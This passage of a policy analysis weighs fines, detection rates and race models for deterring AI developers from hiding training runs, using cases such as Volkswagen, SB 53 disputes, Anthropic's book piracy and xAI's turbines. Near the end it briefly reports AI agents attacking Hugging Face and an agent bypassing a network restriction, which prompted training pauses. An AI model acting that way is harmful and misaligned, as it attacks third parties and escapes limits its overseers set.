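If unsafe companies are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, these limits are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where unsafe development spreads although safe development would leave the companies better off. Han and colleagues think regulation is needed only in this zone.

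Neither condition includes the chance of being found out, because getting caught costs an unsafe company little of its income in a short race. In their example, the prize is 10,000, the market is worth 4 per round and the race lasts 100 rounds. An unsafe company that beats a safe one then earns an average of 150 per round from the prize and 2.4 from sales, so getting caught in every round would cost it less than 2% of its income. In a race of a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.015 per round, and getting caught every time would cost it over 99%. Han and colleagues found that monitoring largely decides how companies behave in such long races, although it can reduce welfare when the risk of disaster is low and speed is useful.

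The result for short races depends on how mild the sanction is. If the authority could also confiscate the prize, the sanction would affect a violator just as a disaster would. With a 60% risk of disaster and a speed advantage of 1.5, safe behaviour would spread if the authority had more than a 44% chance of taking everything. That threshold is well above the 30% that the running example allows even when detection is certain.

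### Weak detection and stronger punishment

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds private regulators to this model, which a government licenses and pays to check AI companies. High-quality regulators catch an unsafe company with probability p_h, and low-quality ones never catch any. A company that is caught is slowed to a fraction φ of a safe company's speed. At φ = 1 it loses only its speed advantage, and at φ = 0 it has to leave the race.

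In the model, a company may comply if it expects the regulator to catch unsafe rivals. A safe company cannot beat an unsafe rival that escapes detection, but it wins two times in three if the regulator catches the rival and halves its speed (φ = 0.5). It therefore has a 40% chance of winning at a detection rate of 0.6 and a 20% chance at a rate of 0.3. Barring the violator completely would raise that 20% to 30%, so stronger punishment only partly makes up for weaker detection in this example. Bova and colleagues also doubt that governments could exclude a powerful company, and point out that Microsoft stayed in its markets after its competition cases.

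With φ = 0.5 and a payment to regulators slightly above the extra cost of good detection, a detection rate of about 0.6 gave the highest average welfare over a wide range of disaster risks and speed advantages. Higher rates reduced welfare by deterring companies from risks that society would have wanted them to take. This over-punishment mattered much less if an AI disaster would also do great harm to outsiders.

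The 0.6 figure is a poor target for a reporting duty, because such a duty doesn't forbid developers to take risks. Over-punishment is a concern mainly where a report can lead to a halt. The figure is also at the top of the plausible range for the probability of finding a run that a developer keeps out of public view, so too little detection is the more likely problem.

Bova and colleagues' result about paying regulators applies more directly. If the government pays only for violations caught, companies develop AI safely while a good regulator is watching, so the regulator earns nothing and stops investing in detection. Unsafe development then returns. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators all the time and taking the money back when they miss a violation. By the same logic, a legislature that judged an AI authority by its income from fines could cut the budget for the detection that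 had made companies report.

Other work on the same race tries to avoid over-punishment. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) added sanctions and rewards to the model. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) limited punishment to companies that broke a promise to act safely. The review *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reported that sanctions on every unsafe company suppressed useful low-risk innovation, while sanctions for broken promises greatly reduced unsafe conduct in the dilemma zone without that side effect. California's SB 53 similarly fines a developer for not following its own published safety framework, though the law requires large developers to publish one.

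### Costs that every competitor bears

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, explains why a cost that falls on everyone may deter nobody. Two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work that people can. Deployment costs I and is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the leader gets most of its value V and the follower gets a share S. If it isn't, both suffer a loss D. Because D appears in both payoffs, it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Each player deploys as soon as V passes

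$$V_P = \frac{I}{(1-2S)\,\pi}$$

If I is $10 billion, π is 0.8 and the follower gets no share, that threshold is $12.5 billion, regardless of how bad the catastrophe would be.

A penalty that only the violator pays doesn't cancel out. Tan proposes that developers post money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without a safety certificate. In Tan's formula, a forfeit of $50 billion raises the threshold to $25 billion. The forfeit has to be 2D to make a player wait as long as society would want, and nobody could pay that if D is the cost of global ruin.

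That figure may be too high. Tan writes that the developer loses the money whether or not anything goes wrong, but the formula includes that loss only when the system turns out to be unsafe, which has a probability of 1 − π. If the developer always lost the money, the same $50 billion would raise the threshold to $75 billion, and the forfeit needed would be 2(1 − π)D, or a fifth of Tan's figure in this example. A forfeit for failing to report would work the same way, since it would not depend on a disaster, but like any bond it would not affect a developer that never came forward to post it.

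Tan accepts that a leader might still pay the forfeit if the winner takes everything, and so also suggests sharing the prize. Giving the follower a quarter of its value raises the threshold to $25 billion, as much as the $50 billion forfeit does in Tan's formula.

A company may also race because it believes it is safer than its rivals. In Tan's model, this belief raises the value of winning by D, the company's loss from a catastrophe, multiplied by the perceived difference in safety. If a catastrophe would cost the company $1 trillion and it thinks it is one percentage point less likely than its rival to cause one, winning is worth an extra $10 billion to it. In the two-company table, that would double both the prize and the expected penalty needed to make the company report.

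### Rivals that can see each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines whether rival firms can deter each other from racing without fines. Two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Both may therefore keep to the pace of safety research, because each expects that speeding up would make the other start racing.

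Whether firms keep holding back depends on the risk and on how long a firm can hide its progress. If the risk is low, they don't hold back permanently, however visible their work is. If the risk is high enough, they can hold back even when progress stays hidden for a long time. If the risk is intermediate, restraint lasts only if progress is discovered soon enough. When safety research moves at half of full speed, a firm that races in secret for six months builds a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can react.

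A reporting duty could shorten that delay and so deter racing even with a modest fine, but only if rivals learn about the runs. Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, supports confidentiality. The two models differ because Armstrong's teams choose once, so news of a close rival only adds pressure, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other's moves. AI companies can clearly react to each other, which favours the second model, but in that model the deterrent is the prospect of rivals racing in response. An authority might compromise by publishing that a company has started a large run while keeping the run's details secret.

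### Leaders, laggards and uncertain odds

Most of these models assume that competitors are alike, which hides a difference between leaders and laggards. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries, a frontrunner and a laggard, that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. A country that wins by racing has an 85% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage.

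In an example where W is 0.5, racing against a paused opponent raises the frontrunner's chance of winning from 70% to 90% and the laggard's from 30% to 50%. The frontrunner expects a payoff of 0.85 from pausing and 0.815 from racing, so it pauses. The laggard expects 0.65 from pausing and 0.675 from racing, so it races. Racing raises each one's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, but the laggard wins less often and so is less likely to cause a catastrophe that would destroy its own payoff.

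*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar result. Pairs of players chose between safe moves, which advanced them one step, and unsafe moves, which advanced them 1.5 steps and earned them 1.4 units more in that round. The player who got furthest won 100 units but could lose out to a setback, which became more likely with each unsafe move. Falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe moves. The game was stylised and had no regulator, so the result is only suggestive about companies. Language models would be a doubtful substitute for human players, since *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found that the models used more extreme strategies than people did in the same game.

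Revenue-based fines are a weak deterrent for companies that earn little. This weakness matters more if laggards are the most tempted to break the rules, because companies with little revenue are often behind in the race.

The models also assume that companies know how likely they are to be caught and how dangerous their AI is. In Bova and colleagues' version, companies see how much effort a regulator is making before they choose how to act, but a developer hiding a training run can only guess how hard anyone is looking. It may also underestimate the danger of its own model, and so have less reason to be cautious.

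The assumption of a single prize may matter most. The lead in AI has changed so often that the race looks more like a series of small prizes than a single large one. In a series, a company is fined for one run while it is still competing and needs money for the next, as in Han and colleagues' long race. But a company may believe that its next system will improve itself and put it permanently ahead, and past changes of leader are weak evidence against that. Such a company would act as if it were in the short race, even if its belief was wrong.

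### Rivals outside the law's reach

A rival abroad may be able to hide its training runs without any risk of a fine. In the two-company table, a domestic company facing such a rival expects $4 billion if it reports and $5 billion minus the expected penalty if it hides. It still reports when the expected penalty is above $1 billion. The foreign rival makes the company poorer but doesn't change the fine needed to deter the company from hiding.

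This result assumes that not reporting adds ten percentage points to the company's chance of winning, whatever the rival does. If a company that reported had a 20% chance of beating an unrestrained rival instead of 40%, not reporting would be worth $3 billion. With a 9% chance of being sanctioned, the fine would then have to be about $33 billion. A company also loses one reason to comply if the regulator can't punish its rival. In Bova and colleagues' example, the safe company's 40% chance of winning comes entirely from the possibility that the regulator catches its opponent. Han and colleagues found that the dilemma zone grows as more teams join, because it becomes more likely that at least one is unsafe and wins. If each of four foreign rivals has an independent 10% chance of racing without restraint, the chance that at least one does is 34%.

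Foreign competition may affect governments more than companies. In the table, a fine that persuades the domestic company to report raises the foreign rival's chance of winning from 50% to 60%. Officials who feared that outcome would have another reason not to seek the full fine.

A law can reach some foreign companies through their sales. The EU's AI Act covers any provider that places a model on the European market, wherever the provider is based, so a developer that wants European customers can't avoid the duty by training elsewhere. A foreign laboratory that sells nothing in Europe can ignore the Act.

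Governments can't fine each other in the same way, so an agreement between them depends more on how quickly each would notice a violation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models a state deciding whether to break an agreement to limit AI development. Keeping the agreement is worth 1. Suppose winning a race is worth 2, losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, and a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the other side would notice quickly, a state that broke the agreement first would have about a 50% chance of winning. Breaking it would then have an expected value of 0.9, so the state keeps the agreement. If slow detection raised the chance of winning to 80%, the expected value would rise to 1.44 and the state would break the agreement.

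## How companies have behaved when enforcement is rare

In the race models, a company weighs what a violation would earn against what it would cost, and acts accordingly. Researchers have also studied what companies actually did, mostly in pollution control, accounting and drug marketing, where regulators have decades of records. There is much less evidence about AI developers. It covers safety plans, copyright, air permits and voluntary promises, but includes no known case of a hidden training run.

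### Reviews of corporate deterrence

Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, searched 41 databases and other sources and found 265 studies of whether laws, inspections or punishments reduce corporate offending. They sorted the results by type of sanction and study design, then averaged each group with enough data. Of the 25 averages, 16 pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce them.

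Across ten estimates that compared companies at one point in time, punishment on its own had no statistically significant correlation with lower offending. The average was 0.083, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In two estimates that followed companies over time, punishment was associated with slightly more offending. Combinations of different sanctions did better, with a statistically significant average correlation of 0.114 for companies, but that accounts for only about 1.3% of the variation in offending.

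Two years later, four of the same researchers examined the question again, using 80 estimates from 58 studies. In *What Works?*, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) found that regulatory policy, which includes inspections, was the only single measure that significantly reduced offending by companies, though not in every type of study. Combinations of measures worked consistently. The researchers recommend regular inspections combined with some cooperation or education.

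These averages are a weak test of the multiplier rule. Regulators tend to punish the worst offenders, so punished companies can look worse than others even if punishment works. Simpson and colleagues say most of the studies could not rule out false relationships like this. Where they could compare study designs, they found more deterrence in the less rigorous ones. Braithwaite (2016), commenting on the later review in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, thought scholars would be surprised by how many useful studies the team had found, but also saw limits in them.

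A study that compares a fined company with its own past also does not measure how much the fine deterred other companies, which may be most of the fine's effect.

### What one fine did to neighbouring paper mills

*Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) measured that wider effect at 217 large American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. Each mill had to report its own water pollution every month, so the researchers could see violations whether or not an inspector came. Inspectors visited each mill about 1.1 times a year on average. Just over 2% of mills broke their limits in an average month, and 99 of the 217 did so at least once. Regulators punished few of the violations they knew about.

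After one additional fine, the statewide violation rate fell by about two-thirds for the following year. Mills that had not been fined improved almost as much as the one that had. Shimshack and Ward argue that managers were unsure how willing their regulator was to punish anyone, and raised their estimates when they saw a neighbour fined. Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect, and an extra inspection reduced violations much less than an extra fine did.

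This result is encouraging for an AI regulator with perhaps 15 companies to watch, all of which would hear about the first fine within hours. But the mills' regulators already had records of the violations. The fine changed how managers expected to be punished once a violation was detected, and a visible fine would not by itself make a hidden training run easier to find.

The study also left out fines for paperwork and reporting errors, the closest equivalent to a missing notice. It relied on the mills to report their pollution truthfully, which they had good reason to do because employees who falsified a report risked prison. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported more pollution when an inspector was present and found no significant difference. They acknowledge that this test would miss a mill that cut its pollution for the visit.

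### Pollution on the days when nobody measures it

The economist Eric Zou showed in 2021 that polluters sometimes pollute less on days when the air is being measured. Many American air monitors recorded particle pollution only every sixth day, on a public schedule. Zou used satellite data to show that particle pollution around these monitors was about 1.6% higher on days when they were off. The gap was largest when an area was at risk of breaking federal limits. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, so local governments may have helped to coordinate the reductions.

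An average gap of 1.6% means most polluters carried on as usual. Many could not easily shut down for a day, or had no reason to. A developer hiding a training run would have a stronger reason to stop, and could save the model's state at any point and resume later. If an authority measured a building's power use every sixth day on a published schedule, a 90-day run that stopped for each measurement would take 108 days. The developer might accept an 18-day delay to keep the run secret, so a power meter would have to run continuously or at times the developer could not predict.

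### Certainty against severity

Researchers disagree about whether it works better to punish more often or more harshly. *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of environmental enforcement, reports that the field studies of ordinary crime Becker cited, and later ones, found that the probability of punishment matters more than its severity, but that laboratory experiments find the opposite. Earlier studies of regulated companies had estimated both effects but never formally compared them.

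The severity of fines does seem to matter to companies. Shimshack and Ward cite work by Sarah Stafford, who found fewer hazardous waste violations after an increase in the maximum penalty. Their own results favour the certainty of being fined. More inspections had little effect, while a fine that managers could see a neighbouring mill pay had a large one. Only eight of the 23 authorities in their data fined any mill for these pollutants in nine years, even though the others could have. On this evidence, doubling the maximum fine would probably achieve less than imposing the existing one for the first time.

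### When exposure costs more than the fine

A company may also lose business when a violation becomes public. Jonathan Karpoff, a finance professor, and his colleagues estimated this loss from share prices in a 2008 study of 585 American companies that regulators had pursued for misstating their accounts. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. The reputational loss, meaning the fall in share value that neither the penalties nor the corrected accounts could explain, was more than 7.5 times the total legal penalties.

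In a 2005 study of 478 environmental violations, by contrast, Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found almost no reputational loss, since the companies' market value fell by only about as much as their legal penalties. A plausible reason is that false accounts hurt investors, who then charge the company more for capital, while pollution mostly hurts people who don't trade with the company.

This difference greatly affects the detection rate needed to deter a hidden training run. Under the revenue formula, the invented developer breaks even at a detection rate of 16.7% if it gains $100 million from silence and faces a $600 million fine. If exposure also cost it 7.5 times the fine in lost business, its total loss would be $5.1 billion and the break-even rate would fall to 2%. A missing notice doesn't directly harm customers or investors, so the pollution result is probably the better guide.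 A developer that had assured its investors or business customers that it reported every run would have more to lose.

Drug companies have kept incurring penalties for decades. Polyak and Zdyrski (2026), in *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?*, cite a count of 482 settlements between drug makers and American governments from 1991 to 2021, worth $62.3 billion, or about $129 million each. They compared 15 of the most heavily penalised companies, grouped by research spending. In each group, the median company's penalties for all 31 years came to between about 4% and 14% of its 2019 revenue. Averaged over the period, that is less than half a percent of 2019 revenue per year.

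Penalties of that size look like a cost of doing business, though the figures don't show how much worse the companies would have behaved without penalties. Polyak and Zdyrski also built a mathematical model of why compliance rises and falls, but they fitted its eight constants to only eight years of data, so the model is weak evidence about causes.

### Volkswagen's hidden software

Volkswagen's diesel fraud is probably the best-known case of a company hiding a technical violation from a regulator and then paying a very large penalty. From the 2009 model year, the company sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. The software switched the emission controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road, where some cars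 emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Official tests could not reveal Volkswagen's emissions cheating, because the cars passed them. The first evidence came from researchers at West Virginia University, who drove two Volkswagens on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment and published the results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a supposed repair. It admitted the cheating only in September 2015, after Californian and federal officials had refused to approve its 2016 diesel models for sale without an explanation. The threat of losing those sales, rather than the threat of a fine, therefore led Volkswagen to confess.

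In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties, about $7,300 for each of roughly 590,000 cars. Courts sent two of its employees to prison, one for 40 months and the other for seven years. By 2020 the scandal had cost the company more than €30 billion, including buybacks, repairs and settlements, or about 15% of its 2015 revenue.

Volkswagen's managers don't seem to have expected a fine this large. In March 2016 the company said that the highest comparable American fine had been $100 million, in a 2014 case about 1.1 million Hyundai and Kia cars, or about $91 a car. At that rate Volkswagen would have owed about $54 million, roughly an eightieth of what it paid. It was defending itself against shareholders who said it had warned them too late, so it had a reason to claim that it expected a small fine. But the earlier fines were in fact small,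 and a manager who looked them up would have had little reason to fear a large one.

The evidence is mixed on whether a very large fine for one company deters others. In January 2024 the engine maker Cummins agreed to pay $1.675 billion, the largest civil penalty ever under the Clean Air Act, to settle American claims about nearly a million pickup truck engines. The government alleged that some had devices to defeat emissions tests and that others, in trucks up to the 2023 model year, had emissions software that Cummins had not disclosed. Cummins did not admit wrongdoing. It had settled a similar case in 1998, along with six other engine makers. If the recent allegations are right, it still went on selling engines with undisclosed software for years after Volkswagen's penalties.

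A hidden training run would probably be harder to detect than Volkswagen's emissions cheating, because outsiders can't test a model that stays inside its developer's data centre. The cheating took about seven years to come to light, even though anyone could buy one of the cars and measure its exhaust.

### The allegations against OpenAI under SB 53

The clearest dispute over an AI developer's compliance with a frontier AI law concerns California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, has accused OpenAI of violating the law. OpenAI denies the accusations, and no court or regulator has upheld them.

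The first accusation came in February 2026, within days of OpenAI releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's own rules required extra safeguards at that level, to keep a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that the company had not applied them. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which OpenAI believed this model could not do.

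The company conceded that its wording was ambiguous and that it had only substitute tests for such independence, not a definitive one. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, thought the wording was clear. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

The second set of accusations, made in September, is about missing risk ratings. In May, OpenAI published a new framework under which it would give every new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI had not assigned tiers in the documents for any of its three major releases since then, which were the preview of GPT-5.6,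 GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied, and that an older internal scheme, the Preparedness Framework, remained the basis of its approach.

OpenAI's documents support part of the factual claim. The contents page of its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists loss of control under "Risk tiers". The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) instead opens with ratings under the Preparedness Framework, which cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian report on the dispute, says that OpenAI did describe a system for Astra that monitors for misaligned behaviour in real time. The Midas Project complains that without a tier, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether this system is the protection the framework requires.

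It is less clear whether the omission broke the law. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, in which case it could have followed its framework without publishing them. But SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a summary of its assessments under its framework when it releases a new frontier model. OpenAI describes the May framework as a public document "focused on specific regulatory obligations", which makes it harder to argue that ratings under a different scheme are enough.

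The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reported that OpenAI had demanded documents from both critics, Encode and the Midas Project. It also reported that both groups had criticised OpenAI's restructuring and that Encode had helped to draft SB 53. OpenAI said the subpoenas were part of its legal fight with Elon Musk. This background is a reason to check the critics' claims against OpenAI's documents, but not to dismiss them.

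Fines for three violations would total at most $3 million, which a company with the hypothetical developer's $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 80 minutes. But a page of risk ratings takes little work to produce, so OpenAI had little to gain by leaving it out. Carelessness, or an honest disagreement about what the framework requires, would explain the omission at least as well as a decision that the fine was worth risking. When California sued OpenAI in November, it relied on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

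### Pirated books and a $1.5 billion settlement

Anthropic's use of pirated books is closer to a hidden training run, because it happened inside the company during development. In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries. A group of authors sued in August 2024, and the lawsuit forced the company to hand over internal records. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that fair use, a legal exception to copyright, covered training models on books and scanning books that Anthropic had bought, but not building a permanent library of pirated copies.

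Anthropic settled in September 2025, before a trial on damages. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files, but did not admit liability. The law allowed up to $150,000 per book for wilful infringement, or $72 billion in total, so the settlement was about 2% of the maximum.

At the time, Anthropic's revenue was running at a little over $5 billion a year, so the settlement was equal to about 30% of a year's sales. Seven months later, in April 2026, revenue was running at $30 billion a year, and the same sum was equal to about 5%.

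The settlement was also far larger than the price of the books. If each of the 480,000 titles had cost $20, Anthropic could have bought them all for about $10 million. On that measure alone, taking them made financial sense only if the company saw less than a 0.7% chance of paying $1.5 billion. But Anthropic was close to judgment-proof when it made the decision in 2021. It was a new company that had just raised $124 million from investors, and it became rich enough to pay $1.5 billion only later. If $124 million was the most it could lose, piracy made financial sense at any chance of punishment below about 8%.

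Anthropic probably gained more in time than in money. Alsup's ruling quotes Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, on wanting to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog". The company saved months of negotiating and buying while it was trying to catch up with OpenAI. In 2024, before the authors sued, it changed its methods and began buying and scanning millions of printed books.

The law was also unsettled, since no court had yet decided whether AI companies could train on copyrighted books. A developer that ignored a clear duty to report a training run would not have that excuse. The facts came out because authors whose books were in known pirate collections had a reason to sue, and the court gave them access to company files. Another lawsuit by authors revealed similar records about Meta's use of a pirate library. An unreported training run would probably come to light this way only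 if a lawsuit about something else happened to expose it.

### xAI's gas turbines in Memphis

In 2024 xAI built a large data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, faster than the local grid could supply it, and brought in gas turbines to make up the difference. In January 2025 it applied for a permit to run 15 of them. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a non-profit legal group, photographed the site from the air that March and counted 35 turbines. The city's mayor said that only 15 were in use. The group then took thermal images, which showed 33 of them giving off heat.

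The group alleged that xAI was breaking the Clean Air Act by running the turbines without a permit. xAI said it was complying with the law, and the county health department said temporary turbines could run without a permit for up to 364 days. In July 2025 the department granted a permit for 15 turbines. The Environmental Protection Agency wrote in a January 2026 rule that large turbines need permits even if they are portable or temporary. This supports the group's reading of the law, but the agency did not find in the rule that xAI had broken it.

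The maximum federal penalty in 2025 was $124,426 a day for each violation. If a court in this dispute had counted each of the 20 turbines missing from the application as a separate violation, the maximum would have been about $17 million a week. By the earlier estimates, a week's delay would cost the hypothetical developer at least $31 million, so such a company would save more by starting early than it could lose in fines, even if it were certain to pay the maximum.

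The aerial pictures gave a small non-profit a fair idea of how much electricity the site could use, but aerial pictures of a data centre can't show what its chips are doing.

### Promises that carried no fine

AI companies have made many promises that no authority could enforce, and their record gives some idea of how they behave when the expected penalty is zero. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues scored 16 companies on the eight commitments the companies had made to the White House in 2023. The average score was a little over half the available points, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83%. On the promise to protect model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

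Those scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company could guard its weights well and say nothing about it, perhaps for security reasons. The low score for security is therefore weaker evidence of broken promises than it appears. It is still relevant to a reporting duty, because such a duty requires disclosure.

Deadlines are easy to check. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. xAI released a draft in February and said it would finish a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline, as the Midas Project pointed out, and published the framework in August. xAI faced no penalty for the delay. Public criticism may have prompted it to publish, or it may have planned to do so anyway.

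In 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on the control of very advanced AI. Of the promises companies have made, this one is the most like a duty that applies during training, because it concerned computers that outsiders could not see. In May 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that the team never received anything close to that amount and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI has never published figures that would confirm or refute this. The allegation became public only because insiders talked, in the weeks when OpenAI was disbanding the team and the team's leaders were leaving.

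### Companies that stopped without a fine

The pauses of 2026 are the best evidence that developers will not always press on. OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company described a two-week halt for models it was preparing to deploy and a longer delay to its largest planned run, which it restarted on 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again after another agent bypassed a network restriction.

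No authority had fined either company over these incidents or ordered it to stop. By the earlier estimates, a two-week delay to the hypothetical developer's next model would cost it between $62 million and $620 million in profit. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses cost similar amounts, each company accepted a loss larger than most fines in American AI law.

The companies probably had mixed reasons for pausing. Both say they fear losing control of their systems, and a model that attacks other companies is also a commercial problem. OpenAI had a public scandal to contain and was already facing Florida's lawsuit, so it had reason to fear legal consequences even without a fine. The pauses were partial, and outsiders know about them mainly from the companies' announcements. An authority could not easily have checked whether training had stopped, for the same reasons it could not easily find a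 hidden run.

Anthropic's earlier safety policy committed it to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Semafor* reported in February 2026 that a new version had dropped this commitment, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Because the leading company changes so often, few companies have such a lead for long. The change fits the race models, in which falling behind makes a company more willing to take risks. However, Anthropic did pause some training six months later, which suggests that a company may act more or less cautiously than its written policy implies.

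Companies also obey direct orders when a breach would be obvious. In June 2026, a federal directive required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models. According to the American law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying. It gave up far more business than the order required. But thousands of customers could have shown that the models were still running, so disobedience would have been discovered almost at once.

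### Why exposed violations are a biased guide to hidden runs

The disputes above differ greatly in how long they took to become public.

| Case | What outsiders could examine | Time before exposure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen's software | Cars on the road | About seven years | Guilty plea and penalties |
| Anthropic's pirated books | Company files, once authors had sued | About three and a half years | Ruling on pirated copies, then settlement |
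| xAI's turbines | The site, from the air | Less than a year | Disputed; permit for 15 turbines |
| OpenAI's safety framework | The company's own publications | Days to months | Allegation, denied |

Violations came to light fastest when outsiders could compare published documents or photograph equipment, and slowest when a company had hidden something inside software or private files. A hidden training run at a known data centre resembles the slower cases, and without customers or victims it might stay hidden even longer.

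The table also includes only violations and alleged violations that somebody noticed. It omits companies that broke a rule and were never suspected, and companies that were tempted but complied, so it can't show how often companies hide violations or how many of them a larger fine would have prevented.

The absence of any exposed training run is also weak evidence of compliance. The European duty to notify took effect in August 2025. If authorities discovered hidden runs at the rate estimated for cartels, about 15% a year, they would have had about a 20% chance of finding a violation by December 2026, even if it began on the first day. If five developers had each hidden a run since that day, there would be about a one in three chance that authorities had found none of them.
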